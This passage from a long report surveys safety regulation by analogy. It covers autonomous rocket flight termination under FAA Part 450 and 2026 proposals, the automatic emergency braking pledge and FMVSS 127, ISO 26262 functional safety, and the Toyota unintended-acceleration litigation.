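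Under eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, an operator whose launch stays below 0.001 must still keep total expected casualties within 0.0001 and the risk to any one member of the public within 1 in a million. The regulation also lets an operator do without flight termination if the FAA agrees that the vehicle has proved reliable enough given the harm it could do.

The thresholds let low-risk launches fly without costly equipment, but they require much more analysis. The FAA recommends simulating at least 300 failed flights for each type of failure in each interval. The results depend on assumptions about wind, how the rocket breaks up, and how many people are indoors. Under the older rule an inspector could check whether the system was there, but under Part 450 the FAA also has to judge whether the operator's model is good enough to show that no system is needed.

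### From an officer to software

In a traditional system a person decides whether to destroy the rocket. An autonomous system makes that decision on board, using rules that people have written before launch. It works as follows:

1. The range and the operator agree on the mission rules. These set out where the rocket may fly and what should trigger termination. The operator turns them into a data file for that flight, and the range requires tests of the file against simulated flights.
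2. Certified core software reads the file. American ranges offer a government-developed program known as CASS, which can serve many kinds of rocket because the rules for each mission are in the data file and not in the program.
3. The operator writes a "wrapper", the software that connects the core program to the rocket's own sensors, computers and firing circuits. The operator must show that this works too.
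4. The rocket carries duplicate units, so that one failed computer does not leave it without protection.
5. During the flight each unit keeps comparing the rocket's position and speed with the rules. If the rocket breaks one, the unit triggers termination without waiting for a person to approve it.

Under Part 450, a flight safety system must act when valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit. It must also act when further flight could cross a limit and either the tracking data have become invalid or the rocket is approaching conditions that could disable the safety system. The rules must allow for the delay between detecting a problem and ending the flight, and they must avoid terminations that would put the public at more risk than letting the rocket continue.

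Automating the decision to destroy a rocket removes the risk that an officer hesitates or that someone holds the officer back. But it makes mistakes in the rules or the software more serious, because nobody on the ground has to confirm the decision, though range staff still monitor the launch on a console. An error could leave a stray rocket flying or destroy a healthy one. The FAA's draft guidance counts both as failures of the safety system.

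SpaceX first relied on an autonomous system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. Vandenberg Space Force Base, home of the Western Range in California, later told users of that range and of the Eastern Range in Florida that they had to switch by 1 October 2025. It cited resilience, lower costs and the capacity to handle more launches. A traditional system needs ground transmitters and a trained crew for every flight, which makes a busy launch schedule expensive to support.

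The ranges set this deadline without being prompted by an accident. They could already require a safety mechanism, and they used that power to require a newer version partly because it would save them money. By then, operators had also shown that the newer version could work.

### Starship's delayed break-up

The first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket, on 20 April 2023, showed that a destruct system can trigger when it should and still not destroy the rocket quickly enough. SpaceX launched from its own site in Texas, so it needed a licence from the FAA but not permission from a military range. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost control and began to tumble. The autonomous destruct system detonated its charges, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later.

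Nobody was hurt, but the 40-second delay undermined the assumption behind safety limits that a rocket will break up soon after the destruct command. If the rocket had been heading towards a town, it could have travelled well past the line where the system was supposed to stop it.

The FAA grounded Starship while SpaceX investigated the accident. SpaceX strengthened the termination system and retested it, and the rocket did not fly again until November 2023. The FAA could enforce the repair because SpaceX needed its permission for the next launch. But the FAA had also licensed the first flight without catching that the charges were inadequate.

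### Insurance for bystanders

Since 1988 federal law has required licensed launch companies to carry liability insurance or show that they can pay claims themselves. The FAA sets the amount by estimating the maximum probable loss. For claims by the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The law caps the required cover for such claims at $500 million. The federal government may pay claims that exceed the cover, up to a further limit, if Congress approves the money.

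Insurers play a smaller part here than the Hartford company did in boiler safety, because the FAA assesses the risk to the public, and the ranges required destruct systems long before insurance became compulsory. A termination system can still lower the price of insurance, because a rocket that can do less damage needs less cover. But an insurer has little reason to worry about losses above the amount it covers, so preventing the largest disasters depends mainly on the ranges and the FAA.

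### Passengers are treated differently

The same regulations do much less for people on board. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating the design or operation of commercial spacecraft to protect their passengers, except in response to a death, a serious injury or an event that came close to causing one. The ban was supposed to last eight years. Congress has extended it several times, and in 2024 moved its end date to January 2028.

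Companies must instead warn passengers in writing about the risks, tell them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and have them sign a consent form. Supporters of the ban call it a "learning period" and argue that early rules could lock an immature industry into poor designs. They add that passengers choose to take the risk, while people under the flight path do not. But passengers may find it hard to judge a danger that even the manufacturer cannot estimate well.

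Some companies have fitted passenger protection anyway. In September 2022 a booster failed during an uncrewed flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard, a rocket that also carries tourists. The capsule's escape motor carried it clear, and it landed by parachute. No FAA rule required the escape system. Protection for bystanders may therefore be mandatory on a rocket while a working escape system for its passengers is optional, depending on whom the regulator has authority to protect.

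### The 2026 proposals

The FAA is revising Part 450 in response to an August 2025 executive order that called for faster licensing. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency plans a broader overhaul of its licensing rules in 2027 and expects to license 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035. *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the United States carried out 217 commercial launches in 2025.

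On 9 November 2026, the FAA published three proposals concerning flight termination and CEc. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that none is in force and that the public had until 9 December to comment. The proposals would leave the 0.001 and 0.01 thresholds unchanged.

One FAA proposal would clarify how to calculate the risk from flights that leave their planned path. The rules require safety limits that keep conditional expected casualties (CEc) at or below 0.01 for such failures, whether the system ends the flight or the rocket flies on. Some applicants misunderstood this and calculated separate figures for the two outcomes, while others counted only one. The FAA would require a single average that covers both, which it estimates would save each operator $1,347.

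Another proposal covers spacecraft that fall from orbit through natural drag, with nobody controlling where they come down. Flight termination does not apply to them. Operators could skip the CEc calculation by showing that the spacecraft would break up enough that a single event would be unlikely to injure several people. The FAA considers this equally safe because the debris scatters over a vast, mostly empty area.

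The most significant change for flight termination would let operators switch the system off for one phase of a flight and on again for a later one. Currently, an operator may stop relying on termination to prevent a disaster only if termination would not materially reduce the risk during the rest of the flight and no especially risky step, such as an engine ignition, remains. The FAA would apply this test to each phase separately. That could make sense for a rocket that crosses empty ocean before it passes over land, but the system might then fail to switch back on correctly in flight.

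Other recent changes also loosen the rules. In October the FAA dropped a rolling limit on the risk that space debris poses to aircraft (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*). On 7 December, Novelly reported two further proposals. The first would exempt companies from the FAA's ground safety requirements at commercial launch sites on government land if they use federal safety services that the agency has already approved. The second would exclude the launch company's staff from a required estimate of the harm debris could cause.

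## Automatic emergency braking: insurer-funded ratings before a federal rule

A rocket company needs permission to launch, but an American carmaker can sell a new model without anyone's approval once it certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. Almost every new car in the United States now has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a crash is about to happen. AEB spread before any federal standard required it, after insurers paid for tests that rewarded it and 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it. Carmakers have until September 2029 to meet the federal standard that now exists, and in November 2026 the government proposed extending the deadline to 2031.

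### From sensor to brake

Radar, cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the road ahead. Software picks out objects the vehicle might hit and estimates how soon it would reach them. The simplest estimate assumes that nobody changes speed:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ closing speed

The closing speed is the difference between the speeds of the two vehicles. A car travelling at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, will reach a stationary car 50 metres ahead in 2.5 seconds. As the time runs down, the system first warns the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. It then brakes by itself if the driver does nothing, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

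How early the system must act depends heavily on speed. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so the car in the example needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. The brakes must be fully on at least 1.25 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle. The same car could stop within about 8 metres from 25 mph, but would need about 48 metres from 62 mph. At the higher speed, the system must detect the obstacle from much further away, when the driver may still be planning to steer around it. Braking early prevents more crashes but also causes more needless stops, and a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The sensors and software can also fail, which ISO 26262 addresses.

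### Ratings that insurers pay for

The Hartford company could refuse to insure a boiler, but car insurers sell policies to drivers and cannot put the same pressure on carmakers. They have instead tried to influence what drivers buy through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit they fund entirely, which tests new vehicles and publishes the results. Carmakers can advertise good ratings and may lose buyers over poor ones.

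IIHS made its AEB tests harder as the technology improved. In the original test, it drove a vehicle toward a dummy car at 12 and 25 mph and measured how much the system slowed the vehicle. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the institute added a pedestrian test in 2019 and later extended it to night-time. In 2024 it replaced the original vehicle test with a higher-speed one that also uses a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. IIHS could make each change without waiting for Congress or a regulator.

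Insurers stood to gain from fewer claims and from better evidence. In 2016 the chairman of IIHS, who ran an insurance company, said that widespread use of AEB would show how it affected insurance losses, so more insurers could consider discounts. Insurers of AI agents may want to pay for evidence about runtime controls for similar reasons.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, runs its own rating programme. It began recommending forward collision warnings in model year 2011 and automatic braking in model year 2018. At first, the programme only showed buyers whether a car had the equipment, which did not affect the car's overall score.

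### The 2016 pledge

AEB was still uncommon as standard equipment when carmakers made their promise. Lowy (2016), in *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022*, reported that 17 of the 194 most popular models came with it and 71 others offered it in an options package.

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make AEB standard, and ten carmakers agreed. By March 2016 there were 20, which together sold more than 99 per cent of new light vehicles in the US. Each promised to fit AEB to at least 95 per cent of its vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that ended in August 2023. Three years later that limit would rise to 10,000 pounds, to include vehicles such as large pickups and vans.

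The pledge required only modest performance. According to IIHS (2016), a system had to cut the vehicle's speed by at least 10 mph in either the 12 mph or the 25 mph test, or by 5 mph in both. A car could therefore pass by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the target, which would still help because it would then have only 36 per cent of its original kinetic energy. The pledge did not require a system to detect pedestrians or to add force when the driver braked too gently.

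By August 2020 ten carmakers had met the first target, but five others were fitting AEB to less than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Several caught up just before the deadline. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Ram, went from 43 per cent in 2021 to more than 95 per cent in 2022. The following year, General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent and Porsche from 70 to 96. All 20 had then met the target for lighter vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The carmakers reported these figures themselves.

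On 2 December 2026 IIHS announced that the carmakers had also met the final target. Stellantis was the last to do so, and had fitted AEB to all of its heavier vehicles. But the pledge never set a separate target for heavier vehicles, so a carmaker could leave many large pickups without AEB as long as 95 per cent of its whole output had it. In 2023 General Motors already met the combined target, although only 6 per cent of its heavier vehicles had AEB.

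### A petition, a mandate and a standard

Some safety advocates wanted a binding rule from the start. In January 2016 Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Public Citizen petitioned NHTSA to require AEB on all light vehicles. They argued that the technology was ready and that nobody could enforce a voluntary promise. They later sued the agency for leaving the petition unanswered.

NHTSA refused the petition in January 2017. It explained in the Federal Register (2017) that it expected the pledge and the government's ratings to bring AEB to substantially all light vehicles. It also warned that an early standard could hold back a fast-changing technology, and that a new rule, including the research behind it, often took six to ten years to reach all new vehicles.

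Congress overrode that choice in November 2021. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directed the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles and set minimum performance standards. NHTSA issued the resulting standard, FMVSS 127, in April 2024. It is much stricter than the pledge:

| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Federal safety standard |
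| Vehicles covered | 95 per cent of each carmaker's output, up to 10,000 pounds | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph; brake at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests by day and in darkness; brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | August 2023 for lighter vehicles, August 2026 for all | September 2029 (proposed: September 2031) |

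In the standard's fastest tests, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough. The 2023 proposal set a limit of 50 mph for tests in which the driver does nothing. Carmakers must also show that their systems do not brake hard in two situations where there is no real danger.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the text of the rule, explains why the agency went beyond the pledge. The vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, the fastest speed in the pledge's tests. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, and 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes. About 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

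### The industry's challenge and the proposed delay

Carmakers objected mainly to the requirement to avoid contact. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024. It preferred the European standard, under which a system may prevent a collision or make it less severe. NHTSA corrected some details that November but kept the requirement. The association went to court on 17 January 2025. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), cites NHTSA data in which only one tested vehicle met the stopping requirements.

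NHTSA had described its test results more favourably, reporting that many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided both the car and the pedestrian dummy at speeds above those in its existing test procedures. Both accounts can be true, because the standard requires a car to pass every test, and one that does well in most of them might still fail the fastest or darkest.

The court paused the case in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the standard. The 2029 deadline stayed in force during the pause (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking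 Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for data on needless braking, and the public has 60 days to comment.

Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years to comply and about 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes insurers. However, a system that merely satisfies the pledge could fall far short of the standard, so the 90 per cent figure does not settle whether the delay is necessary.

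NHTSA would find it harder to drop the standard than to delay it, because Congress has ordered one and insurers have previously sued the government over a safety rule and won. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit passive restraints, meaning airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. NHTSA withdrew the rule in 1981, after concluding that most carmakers would choose automatic belts that people could detach. State Farm and other insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the withdrawal was arbitrary, partly because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone. The ruling sent the question back to the government, which issued a new passive-restraint rule in 1984. Congress then made airbags compulsory in a 1991 law that took full effect later that decade.

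### Measured crash reductions

The largest study of AEB is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and the government. Nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs the project, matched these vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had been in a crash between 2016 and 2023.

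Crash reports do not show how far each car had travelled, so the study used crashes that AEB should not affect as a substitute. A car's own AEB can stop it from hitting the car in front, but should make little difference to how often other cars hit it from behind. The basic calculation is:

crash reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that among cars without AEB, 1,000 run into the car in front for every 1,000 that are hit from behind. If only 500 run into the car in front for every 1,000 hit from behind among cars with AEB, the reduction is 50 per cent. The study also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the age of the car. The method would overstate the benefit if needless braking led other drivers to hit cars with AEB more often, but separate comparisons based on mileage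 support the method.

AEB reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1 per cent overall. The reduction was 55.3 per cent for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8 per cent for those with a serious or fatal one. The last figure is less certain (95 per cent confidence interval: 36.2 to 46.9 per cent). Newer systems worked better, reducing all rear-end crashes by 51.6 per cent for vehicles from model years 2021 to 2023, compared with 45.5 per cent for those from 2015 to 2017.

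Pedestrian systems did much less, reducing frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5 per cent. The estimated reduction in serious and fatal crashes was 10 per cent, but there were too few of these to rule out no effect. IIHS research from 2022 had found that the systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 per cent. PARTS also counted cyclists, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

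IIHS's results for rear-end crashes are closer to those of PARTS. Its earlier research found that AEB cut these crashes by about half. Its study of pickups, described in F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*, used police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. It found that AEB lowered the rate at which pickups rear-ended other vehicles by 43 per cent.

The PARTS researchers knew whether a car had AEB, but not whether the driver had switched it off. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the government pays for the work, but every participant, including the carmakers, must agree before the partnership acts. IIHS found similar results for rear-end crashes, which makes it less likely that this arrangement distorted the main finding.

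### Did the pledge help or delay regulation?

Supporters of the pledge can point out that all 20 carmakers had equipped nearly all their lighter vehicles with automatic emergency braking by August 2023, six years before the federal deadline, or eight if NHTSA's proposed delay goes through. The late rush by Stellantis, General Motors and Porsche suggests that the pledge's deadline changed what some carmakers did, though competition and IIHS awards also gave them reasons to act.

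But the federal deadline is late partly because NHTSA cited the pledge when it refused to start writing a rule. By its own estimate of six to ten years, a rule would have reached all new vehicles between 2022 and 2026 if it had granted the petition in 2016. The pledge therefore probably saved closer to the three years that NHTSA claimed at the time. Other governments also moved faster. According to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023), European law made AEB standard in 2022, although the requirement initially applied only to newly approved models.

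Critics also attacked the low standard. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, told Lowy that the long lead time was "all about the auto companies saving money". Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety predicted that the pledge would save few lives, if any. The PARTS results look much better than that, but many carmakers fitted systems well above the minimum, so the results do not show what the minimum alone would have achieved. A rule written in 2016 might not have been very strict either, because 2025 models still have trouble passing the hardest tests in the current one.

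The critics' case is strongest for pedestrians, whom the pledge left out. IIHS has since rewarded carmakers whose cars detect pedestrians, but ratings may not bring good systems to every car. NHTSA observed that only about 70 per cent of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view equipment while it relied on ratings to promote them. It also doubted that ratings would work as quickly for pedestrian braking, which protects people outside the car.

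## Electronics in cars: a voluntary standard enforced by contracts and courts

Automatic braking depends on electronics, which can fail. A faulty sensor or a software error could make a car brake hard on an empty road or accelerate when nobody has touched the pedal. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly or failing into a safe condition. The main consensus standard for functional safety in cars is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018.

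No general statute requires a carmaker to follow ISO 26262. But carmakers demand it from their suppliers, and a company that ignored it would have trouble defending itself in court after a fatal fault.

### Descent from an industrial standard

ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission first issued in 1998. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment under control, such as one that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. It ranks safety functions from level 1 to level 4. The higher the level, the more the designer must do to show that the function will work.

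Other industries were using similar rankings by then. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) lists schemes for aircraft software from 1992, car software from 1994 and railways from 1997. The 1994 scheme came from MISRA, a British motor industry group, so carmakers had guidance on safety-critical software 17 years before ISO 26262.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of the standard on early design, covers random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random failures include a component wearing out or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory. Systematic failures come from design mistakes and include all software bugs. Engineers can estimate how often random failures will happen, so the standard sets numerical targets for them. They cannot reliably estimate how often undiscovered bugs will cause failures, so the standard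 instead prescribes how to specify, write, review and test software.

### From a hazard to a level

The work starts before anyone designs a circuit. A team defines the system, lists the ways it could malfunction, and combines each malfunction with the situations in which it might happen. It then rates each combination on three scales:

| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (S1 to S3) | Light or moderate injuries | Life-threatening or fatal injuries |
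| Exposure (E1 to E4) | The situation is very rare | The situation takes up more than 10 per cent of driving time |
| Controllability (C1 to C3) | At least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm | Fewer than 90 per cent could |

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding up the class numbers produces the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

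In one example of unwanted acceleration, a car is moving slowly through a town when its engine computer opens the throttle fully, although the driver has not pressed the pedal. The car could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. People often drive in towns, so the exposure is E4. If the team expects that more than one driver in ten would fail to brake in time, the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, so preventing this malfunction is a level D task.

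The last rating is the most debatable. If the team believed that 95 per cent of drivers would stop the car, the level would fall to C, or to B at 99 per cent. Ekkehard Helmig, a lawyer who advises car suppliers, argues in a paper for the conference organiser IQPC that such ratings rest on subjective assumptions about a "representative driver" who is alert and obeys the rules. He describes a known defect in which the engine fails at high speed and the driver must cross lanes of lorries to reach the hard shoulder. Manufacturers rated it A, but Helmig thinks it should have been D.

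### Mechanisms and failure targets

The team next writes a safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate unless the driver or the cruise control requests it". The goal has the same level as the hazard, and engineers choose safety mechanisms to meet it. Many of these mechanisms were in use long before the standard. Toyota's electronic throttle, for instance, had two sensors on the accelerator pedal. If one failed, the computer limited how far the throttle could open. If either sensor showed that the driver had released the pedal, the computer cut fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute.

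Another common mechanism is the watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless the software signals it regularly. Each mechanism should bring the system to a safe state soon enough to prevent harm. For an engine, that can mean idling, but a car on a bend still needs its steering, so a steering system may have to keep working after a fault.

For level D, the hardware has three targets:

- Random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour).
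- At least 99 per cent of failures in the safety-related hardware, weighted by how often they occur, should be harmless by themselves or covered by a safety mechanism.
- Of those remaining failures, at least 90 per cent should not stay hidden. A dead backup sensor, for example, does no harm until the main sensor also fails, so the system should detect it before then.

Koopman's figures show why such a low failure rate matters. Suppose that a chip suffers a fault every 100,000 hours and that 2 per cent of faults are dangerous, which makes 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and an American car runs for about an hour a day, so one year's production runs for 157 million hours annually:

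157 million hours × 0.2 per million hours ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year

At the level D rate there would be only 1.6. To reduce the number to 1.6, the safety mechanisms would have to catch about 95 per cent of the dangerous faults.

### Carmakers write the standard into contracts

Carmakers made ISO 26262 part of their supplier contracts before it took effect, according to Helmig's paper for IQPC. They needed some way to control a long supply chain because they could not inspect all of the work themselves. A carmaker may buy a braking system from one company, which buys the chip from a second, which licenses part of the chip's design from a third.

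The standard therefore calls for a development interface agreement between customer and supplier, which sets out who will do each safety task and what evidence they must hand over. If the carmaker needs level D from the braking system, the system's maker has to demand suitable evidence from the chip company, and so on down the supply chain. A supplier that refuses can lose the order, and it has few other carmakers to sell to.

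This brings in companies that never deal with a carmaker directly. Embedded Computing Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains* (2018) describes Arteris, a Californian firm that designs building blocks for chips. Arteris does not know what the finished car will need, so it writes down its assumptions about how customers will use each block. The interface agreement then commits both sides to those assumptions.

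Contracts can also produce paperwork without much checking. Embedded Computing Design reported that Thomas Maier of TÜV SÜD, a company that sells certification, told an industry event in 2018 that a customer cannot be sure what a level C certificate is based on. Some assessors only check that the supplier has the right procedures, while others examine the product. The standard requires some reviewers to be independent of the people whose work they check, especially at the higher levels, but Helmig complains that it never defines independence in legal terms. A safety manager employed by the supplier may be under pressure to keep to the schedule and budget. Steamboat inspectors who depended on fees from boat owners had a similar conflict of interest.

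### The German airbag ruling

Contracts bind suppliers, while product liability law puts pressure on the carmaker. Under that law, the state of the art means the best safety practice technically available when a product was sold, and Germany's highest civil court takes a demanding view of it.

On 24 April 2003, two side airbags went off in a BMW 330d without a crash. The driver said it happened when he hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that the airbags injured an artery in his neck and led to a stroke. An appeal court in Jena rejected his claim. An expert had said BMW could have put ultrasonic sensors around the car to confirm contact with an object before the airbags fired, but the court considered such systems complex, costly and beyond the state of the art.

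The federal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that decision in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). It held that a manufacturer must take every reasonable safety measure that the latest science and technology make possible. An industry's customary precautions can lag behind what is possible, so following them is no defence. But a manufacturer need not use ideas that exist only as plans or are still in trials. It generally has to adopt a safer design only once that design is ready for series production.

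Whether a safety measure is reasonable depends on its cost, its effect on sales, the size of the danger, and the balance of costs and benefits. Threats to life justify more expense than threats to property. If no reasonable design can remove a danger, the manufacturer must consider whether to sell the product at all. If it does sell the product, it may have to warn users.

BMW had recalled an earlier model in 1999 because its side airbags could go off by mistake, and had then changed the software. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled that wrongly believing it had fixed a known danger did not excuse the company. The court did not decide whether BMW was liable and sent the case back to Jena for more fact-finding.

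The ruling goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*, in which some tugs already carried radios, because it lets courts hold a manufacturer to a safer design that no competitor has adopted yet. Although it came two years before ISO 26262, it helps explain the standard's influence, since a carmaker that left out a mechanism widely used under the standard could hardly claim the technology was unavailable. The ruling also weakens compliance as a defence, because a standard, like industry practice, can fall behind what is possible.

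### Toyota and NASA's search for an electronic cause

The best-known American dispute over car software concerns a system that Toyota designed before ISO 26262 existed. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between pedal and throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor. Drivers of various Toyotas later reported that their cars had sped up by themselves.

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, reached more than 100 mph in San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. The driver, Mark Saylor, was an off-duty highway patrol officer, and a passenger phoned the emergency services before the crash. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars over floor mats and later over sticking pedals, but some complaints fitted neither explanation.

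The federal regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be responsible. *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes how NASA's engineers studied the throttle's design, searched more than 280,000 lines of software, and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. When they exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

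NASA identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without leaving a fault code. One way would require two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors. In one faulty pedal, the team found a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that had grown between two contacts and caused a short circuit. That short circuit could have been the first of the two faults. The other way would require a software malfunction in the main processor that the monitoring system did not detect. NASA looked for a bug that could cause such a malfunction and found none.

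Complaint records did not clearly implicate the electronics either. NHTSA received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. Reports did not rise across all models when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, but they rose after publicity. Some drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal, but NASA could not estimate how many.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but warned that a lack of proof did not rule them out. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, omitted that warning when he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

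### The software evidence in Bookout

In September 2007 Jean Bookout, aged 76, was driving a 2005 Toyota Camry in Eufaula, Oklahoma, when it sped through an intersection and crashed. Bookout was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. The plaintiffs said 150 feet of skid marks showed that she was braking while the throttle was open.

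Their main software expert, Michael Barr, had led a team that spent about 18 months with Toyota's code in a secure room in Maryland. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, described a chain of failures. The main processor ran 24 programs, or tasks. A table in its memory held one bit for each task to show whether it was active, and nothing protected that table from corruption. A bug or a stray particle could therefore change one bit and stop a task.

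One task, known in court as Task X, read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. If it stopped running, the driver could no longer control the throttle with the pedal, but a separate task would keep powering the throttle motor. The throttle could stick at its last setting, or open wider if the corruption also changed the stored throttle command.

Barr testified that Task X also contained all five of the fail-safe modes NASA had described, so they would stop working if the task died. The watchdog could not detect the death of most tasks. A second chip checked the brake signal, but it reacted only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when Task X died would have to take their foot completely off the brake to trigger a response. In one test of a task's death, a car set to cruise at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe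 acted for 30 seconds.

NASA had also lacked some of this information. It believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but the memory in the 2005 Camry could not. Toyota had told NASA that a critical area of memory was at most 41 per cent full, while Barr calculated 94 per cent. NASA never received the software for the second chip. Toyota did not have a copy either, because its supplier, Denso, had written it.

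Barr proposed having the second chip restart the main computer whenever the driver braked and the throttle did not close. He said this would have added nothing to the cost of each car, because the chip already had the necessary inputs and spare capacity. In Learned Hand's formula, the burden of the precaution (B) would have been close to zero, apart from the cost of writing and testing the extra code.

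Barr's team also counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA's voluntary industry rules for writing software in C. Koopman, who also testified for the plaintiffs, acknowledges that no law required Toyota to follow MISRA's guidelines, but argues that they show what careful engineers were doing at the time.

### The verdict and what remained disputed

On 24 October 2013 the jury ordered Toyota to pay $3 million and found that it had acted with "reckless disregard" for others. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013) reported that this was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate, and that the company had won three earlier trials. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) adds that none of the earlier juries had heard evidence about software defects.

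The jury was due to consider punitive damages next, but Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum within hours, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). It then negotiated settlements in hundreds of other injury cases. The software evidence therefore never went before an appeal court, and Toyota continued to deny that its throttle system was defective.

Barr had told the jury that the death of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash, which is all a civil case requires, but he could not identify the specific bug with certainty. Restarting the car would have erased the evidence. A critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) calls this theory "not credible". Its author, whose firm later worked for several carmakers, argues that if Task X had died before Bookout braked, pressing the pedal would have triggered the brake check, which would have returned the throttle to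 idle about 200 milliseconds later.

Barr's theory therefore works best if Task X died while Bookout was already braking and she never fully released the brake pedal afterwards. But a driver who is braking has usually taken their foot off the accelerator, so the last throttle setting should have been low. The corruption that killed the task would probably also have had to change the throttle command. Barr argued that a single event could do both, but this is a stronger claim than saying a task could die unnoticed. The dispute was still going in December 2017, when Koopman published a rebuttal to another article by the same critic, David Cummings (Chapman, 2017, *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*).

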